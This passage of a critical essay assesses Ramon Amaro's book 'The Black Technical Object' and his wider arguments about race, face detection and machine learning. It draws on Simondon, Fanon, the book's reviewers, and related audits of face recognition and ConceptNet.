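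Comparing the police system with the Mirror raises a further difficulty. Amaro calls both cases face detection, but the Mirror failed to find a face, whereas the police system put the wrong name to one, which makes a person a suspect. Someone whom the cameras can't detect is, if anything, safer from the police. This suggests a strong argument for refusal, because engineers who teach detectors to find every face also help the police to follow everyone.

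Amaro warns that face detection reduces people's chances in life when it is used in police surveillance and workplace oversight, and he asks whether a universal gaze would limit those who have "little or no desire for inclusion". He doesn't say outright that better recognition widens surveillance. It can, because a system that works on more people can be used on more people, and fewer mistakes may make it easier to defend. Whether it does in practice depends on the law and on police budgets, which the essay doesn't discuss.

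Amaro proposes a change of attitude instead. He takes from the theorists Stefano Harney and Fred Moten the axiom that there is nothing wrong with blackness, so Black people do not need to be "corrected" until a system can read them. When a system fails to match someone, that person can then take the failure as a chance to see that they were already whole. In the essay on AI's "unclear geometries", Amaro finds a model in the abstract painter Jack Whitten, who dragged a squeegee across wet canvas and left part of the result to chance. Amaro wonders whether machine learning could likewise aim at something new instead of restoring an existing category.

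This has some appeal as a way to live with misrecognition, and it explains why a perfect detector wouldn't satisfy him. It is much less useful as a guide to what anyone should build or forbid. It is also hard to see what would count against the theory. If a system misses Black faces, that confirms the white standard, and if it finds them, it has absorbed them into that standard. An engineer therefore can't use the theory to judge whether a change has helped.

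The two positions are also closer than they look in the essay. Buolamwini went on to campaign for a halt to police use of face recognition, so someone can measure a system's errors and still want it switched off. Audits like hers provide some of the best evidence for refusing such systems. Amaro's question is still fair to ask an auditor, because a low error rate doesn't show that anyone should have to be recognisable.

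## The Black Technical Object and its reviewers

Amaro took this question further in a book, *The Black Technical Object: On Machine Learning and the Aspiration of Black Being*. Libraries date it 2022 and Amaro's biographies 2023, probably because the American edition came out only that March. He expanded it from his thesis while lecturing at UCL. The 230-page book includes much of his earlier work. The first chapter keeps the title "As If", and later ones return to universities that model their students and to the colonial history of statistics.

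Amaro still argues against the usual fix, in which engineers merely add Black faces to a system that treats white faces as the prototype. He writes that the "white object remains whole" and the Black face looks fragmented beside it. A simple example doesn't fully support this. Suppose a shape model measures one distance on the face, and it is 30 units in 90 white faces and 40 in 10 Black ones, though real faces overlap far more than this. The average is 31, so the white faces are 1 unit away from it and the Black faces 9. With 90 of each, the average is 35 and every face is 5 units away. The white face is no longer the standard, although the model still measures everyone against an average.

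The book's main addition to the thesis is an account of Blackness that doesn't start from any such standard. Amaro relies for this on Simondon, whom he used less in the thesis.

### Individuation and the technical object

Simondon thought philosophers went wrong by starting with finished individuals and then looking for what made them. He often used the example of a crystal. If you dissolve a lot of sugar in hot water and let it cool undisturbed, the water holds more sugar than it normally could, yet it may stay liquid for days. If you then drop in a single grain, crystals grow around it, each layer serving as the base for the next. They take form from a tension in the solution, not from a finished crystal already in the water. Simondon called this process individuation. *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique* (2025) explains that he applied the same idea to living things, personalities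 and groups.

Amaro and Murad Khan had already applied individuation to race in *Towards Black Individuation and a Calculus of Variations* (2020). They argued that people who begin with "the Black individual" start from a finished product, as if the stereotype existed before the person. Amaro and Khan proposed that Black existence is "a process of individuation" and not "a final outcome" of race. Racism acts on a person who is already forming, and it explains only part of who they become. On this view, when a detector misses a Black face, the gap is in the detector's data and not in the person.

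Amaro and Khan also describe the racial order as metastable, like the sugar solution, which looks settled but can change suddenly. They hope that "invention", a word they take from Fanon, will set off the change. They use it for moments when people stop adapting to the image others have of them and make a new one. But racist institutions have survived many shocks, and the essay offers no way to test whether a society is metastable, as dropping in a grain does for a sugar solution.

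The mathematics in the title doesn't help. The calculus of variations finds the curve that makes some total as large or as small as possible. A standard example is the shortest path between two points, which minimises the length

L = ∫ √(1 + y′(x)²) dx

where y′ is the slope of the path at each point. If the points are 8 metres apart, the straight line is 8 metres long. A path that runs straight to a point 3 metres to the side of the midpoint, and then straight on to the end, is 10 metres long. If the detour is only 10 centimetres, the path is just 2.5 millimetres longer than the straight line. Near the best path, small changes hardly matter.

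Amaro and Khan use the calculus as a metaphor, but not an especially good one. They want small changes to matter a great deal, so the crystal suits their argument better. They also define a function as an activity "expected of a person or group", which is the word's everyday meaning, not its mathematical one.

Simondon thought about machines in a similar way. In early air-cooled engines, the fins on the cylinder only shed heat. In later ones, the fins also stiffened the cylinder head, so engineers could make it thinner. The parts came to depend on one another, and the engine took form over generations of design. Simondon called a machine understood this way a technical object. He complained that people who see only its usefulness treat it as a stranger.

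Amaro connects this stranger with Fanon's description of himself as an object among other objects. The Black technical object arises where the two meet, and in the last chapter Amaro wishes he could free both Black life and machine learning. The parallel is suggestive, since engineers may well use machine learning for less than it could do, but it is limited because a classifier, unlike a person, loses nothing when someone treats it as a tool.

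### From the thesis to the book

Amaro also tried out his ideas in public. In *Uncovering Race* (2019), a Goldsmiths project that ran into 2020, he asked whether Blackness could have a relationship with computation "other than the negation of Black life". He presented the work at venues including the Milan Triennale, the Barbican in London and the Yale School of Art. He described its method as machine learning, because each performance, exhibition or text served as data for the next. But a learning system also needs some measure of error to show whether the next attempt is better, and he described none. The project was a series of works that built on one another, which is normal for an artist but doesn't test the theory.

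Amaro's one documented appearance at a machine-learning conference was at NeurIPS, one of the field's largest. Black in AI, a network of Black researchers in the field, hosted the *Fireside Chat with Dr. Ramon Amaro* (2020) there, a conversation about his book two years before it came out. The invitation shows that some researchers wanted to hear from him, but it is not known what they thought of the book's argument.

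The last step was Amaro's exchange with Ezekiel Dixon-Román, one of his thesis examiners. *Haunting, Blackness, and Algorithmic Thought* (Dixon-Román and Amaro, 2021) discusses artificial faces made by generative adversarial networks. Dixon-Román pointed to the faces' blurred patches and mismatched accessories. He argued that a finite model can't absorb everything, and that the colonial past "haunts" it in such breaks. His argument rests heavily on small flaws that appeared on faces of every colour and that later image generators have largely removed.

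Amaro's first example was a Reddit user called Deepfakes, who in 2017 put Hollywood actresses' faces onto the bodies of performers in pornographic films. The user defended this as a way to show what people "with bad motivations" might do with the technology. Amaro objected that the programmer had taken on the role of ethicist merely because he could code, and had used women's bodies to make his point.

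In the exchange, Amaro mainly argues that people should turn away from "the futile battle for and against recognition". This goes further than "As if", which presented refusal as the alternative to inclusion. Someone who spends their life fighting recognition still defines themselves in relation to the machine, and Amaro wants a sense of self that doesn't depend on whether the machine recognizes them. This is sensible as psychology but riskier as politics, because the police won't stop using a bad system unless somebody fights that battle.

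In the same piece, Amaro changed "becoming-Black of the world", a phrase from the Cameroonian historian and political theorist Achille Mbembe, to "a becoming-Black of technology". In 2025 he told Design Academy Eindhoven that the book's title alludes to Mbembe's phrase, which he took to mean that power, having exhausted the Global South, now turns on people in the North and excludes them in new ways. In this reading, "Black" becomes "not a fixed identity, but a symbolic container" for anyone or anything denied a full life, including ideas and cultures.

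Amaro had already made this link in the 2021 essay, before the interview. But the wider meaning doesn't fit the book's main case well. Face detectors failed on particular people because of how they looked, which a term covering everyone whom power excludes can't explain. He may also have stressed the wider meaning because the interviewer had just suggested that the book was "a question for all of us".

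### Keating's review

The most detailed assessment of the book's philosophy appeared in July 2025 in *Tecnoscienza*, an Italian journal of science and technology studies. Keating (2025), a review also titled *The Black Technical Object*, begins with Heidegger, Simondon and Bernard Stiegler, the philosophers who usually dominate this subject. Thomas Keating, of Linköping University in Sweden, thinks this tradition has largely ignored race. He credits Amaro with challenging the omission, and above all with bringing Simondon and Fanon together, which few writers had tried.

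Keating also values the book's history of machine learning. Amaro treats machine learning as an "assemblage of human, technical, social, economic, and political processes" and not simply as a set of methods. Researchers who used classification trees in the 1970s and 1980s also made non-mathematical statements about what their results meant, and few people questioned these statements. Separating such statements from the results is useful. For example, a tree can correctly show that applicants from one district repaid fewer loans, but the bank goes beyond the calculation if it then says that people from there are unreliable.

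Keating praises Amaro for combining Fanon and Simondon, but his main doubt is how the two can form a single theory. For Fanon, society produces the racialised person. Simondon starts before there is any individual, with potential that has yet to take form. If society makes someone Black, it is hard to see what Black being could have been beforehand.

Keating sets out the book's answer. Amaro describes Black being as "an ontogenetic phase of existence prior to the racialized body", meaning a stage in a being's formation before race fixes it. Because this stage doesn't fit the racial order, it keeps the potential for other ways of living, including collective ones. Amaro calls this view of Black being a return to Blackness's "nonessentialist origins". Keating notes that he briefly departs from Fanon here.

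I don't think this fully removes the difficulty. If the stage comes before race, Amaro needs a reason to call it Black. A reason drawn from the history of racism would bring society back into the account, and any other reason starts to look like the fixed racial essence he rejects. He could say that the name is retrospective, as when people call a liquid a sugar solution because they know what will crystallise from it. But the sugar is already in the water, so that comparison also suggests an essence.

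Keating nonetheless calls the book "a formidable contribution" and expects it to appeal to researchers across the social sciences. He doesn't assess its technical claims or ask what an engineer should do with it.

### Lawyers, computer scientists and the question of influence

International lawyers have also discussed the book. In a review, one welcomed the refusal of recognition as an alternative to the usual calls for more inclusive data, but found it hard to see how anyone could carry it out. People can't easily keep their data out of systems that collect it everywhere.

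No machine-learning researcher is known to have answered the book in print. This may have little to do with Amaro, since AI conference papers rarely focus on race. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 254 papers, about one in 270, focused on race, and more than half of them appeared at three ethics conferences. Of 2,182 papers on AI safety, eight mentioned race. The method misses papers that discuss race only in the main text, but the numbers are too low for that to be the whole explanation. Most researchers have probably never come across Amaro's argument, so the lack of a response doesn't mean they rejected it.

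Some computer scientists have reached similar conclusions independently of Amaro. Nina da Hora's *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), which doesn't cite him, argues that more accurate face recognition leaves the basic harm in place. The paper describes how a real type of system processes a face. The software starts with about two million pixel values from a surveillance scene, marks five points on the face, straightens it into an image of 12,544 pixels and reduces that to 512 numbers. It then compares those numbers with another face's and produces a single similarity score. Institutions treat the score as the person's identity, and da Hora wants them to stop using it to decide anyone's rights or access.

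Da Hora builds on the Brazilian philosopher Sueli Carneiro, so this may not reflect Amaro's influence. Writers who share an interest in Black thought can reach the same ideas independently, though a missing citation doesn't prove that someone hasn't read him. Reviews show that specialists found the book worth arguing with, and citations show that later authors wanted to mention it, but neither can show that anyone changed or withdrew a system because of it. That would require evidence of an engineer's or official's decision and the reasons for it.

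### What an engineer could do with the book

Like the thesis, *The Black Technical Object* gives engineers no design to build or test to run, although Amaro calls for an "alternative algorithmic praxis". He would reply that a test needs a target, and that he is asking whether the target is right.

That is a fair reply, but his philosophical starting point doesn't rule out testing. In *AI and Blackness* (2021), Christopher Dancy, a computer scientist, and P. Khalil Saucier, a Black studies scholar, also begin with Fanon and Wynter and want to get beyond bias and representation, yet they audited ConceptNet, a public network of everyday concepts whose developers had already tried to remove bias. They measured how closely it related racial terms to words for the human and the less than human. "White woman" was much closer to "woman" than "black man" was to "man", and "black man" was more closely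 related to the less-than-human terms.

The evidence is thin in places. The network had 41 links for "white man", six for "black man" and none for "black woman", so the software had to estimate the last from similar words. But the developers of ConceptNet could check the result and respond to it. Dancy and Saucier also give designers more guidance than Amaro does, by suggesting questions for them to ask.

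Amaro offers what he calls, following Fanon, "effective disalienation" instead of a procedure. This means that people stop seeing themselves through the image a racist society has made of them. As in "As if", a machine's failure to match someone can start this process, an effect the book calls the "power of misrecognition".

The legal reviewer worried that this could overburden racialised people. They would have to free themselves from an inferiority that society had taught them while still dealing with the institutions that taught it.
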